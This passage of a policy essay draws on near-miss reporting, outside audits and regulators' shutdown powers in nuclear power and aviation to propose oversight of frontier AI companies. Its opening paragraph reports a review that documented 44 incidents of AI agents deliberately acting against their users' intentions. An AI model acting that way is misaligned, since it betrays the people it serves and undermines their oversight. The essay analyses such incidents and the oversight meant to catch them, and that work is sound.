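Neither law does much to collect reports of near misses, which taught the airlines a great deal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 shows that such material exists. It used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Barkett and colleagues want an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one for pilots. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI companies, so a detailed report about a large hacking test could identify its source at once. A rule that defines in advance which near misses companies must report would rely less on anonymity.

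### Outside audit

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They did this partly out of self-interest, since an accident at any plant could close the rest, and insurers came to use the inspectors' ratings. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by about 2000. The government also tightened its supervision in those years, so the inspections do not explain the whole decline. Auditing can fail when the manufacturer does much of it itself, as happened with the 737 MAX.

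Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. The researchers recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors would then see more private information and look more widely at how the company makes decisions. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might benefit from more auditing, but they also propose rules against conflicts of interest and a body to audit the auditors.

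Audits need more adaptation than the other remedies because an AI company may be using a different model internally six months after an inspection, while a plant will have changed little. Kroll and colleagues warn that documents and checks can become "expensive but meaningless rituals". This is more likely if auditors copy a checklist from an industry with different problems. California's law requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to hire any.

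### Authority to stop work

In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty, although no accident had happened. The plant stayed closed for two years.

The same regulator was less firm with Davis-Besse in Ohio, the plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the reactor for an inspection by the end of the year, but the regulator let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced the delay. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It let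 the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

The power to stop work therefore helps only if people use it before they have proof of disaster. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving this power to safety staff whose managers are not responsible for the release date, and making each stage of a release depend on positive evidence of safety. Kroll and colleagues stress that an organisation must agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is such an agreement, though OpenAI can change it. An official critic without independence or influence may change nothing, and experiments on teams found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when everyone knows the dissent is only a role.

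Legal powers do not cover all the places where the risk now arises. The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but this power covers models on the European market, and OpenAI had never sold the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. California's law relies on fines. The people running a test usually have to stop it themselves. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests for about two months while the National Cyber Security Centre helped it tighten its security. But AISI sells no models and has no competitor that could overtake it during a pause, so a company might not wait as long.
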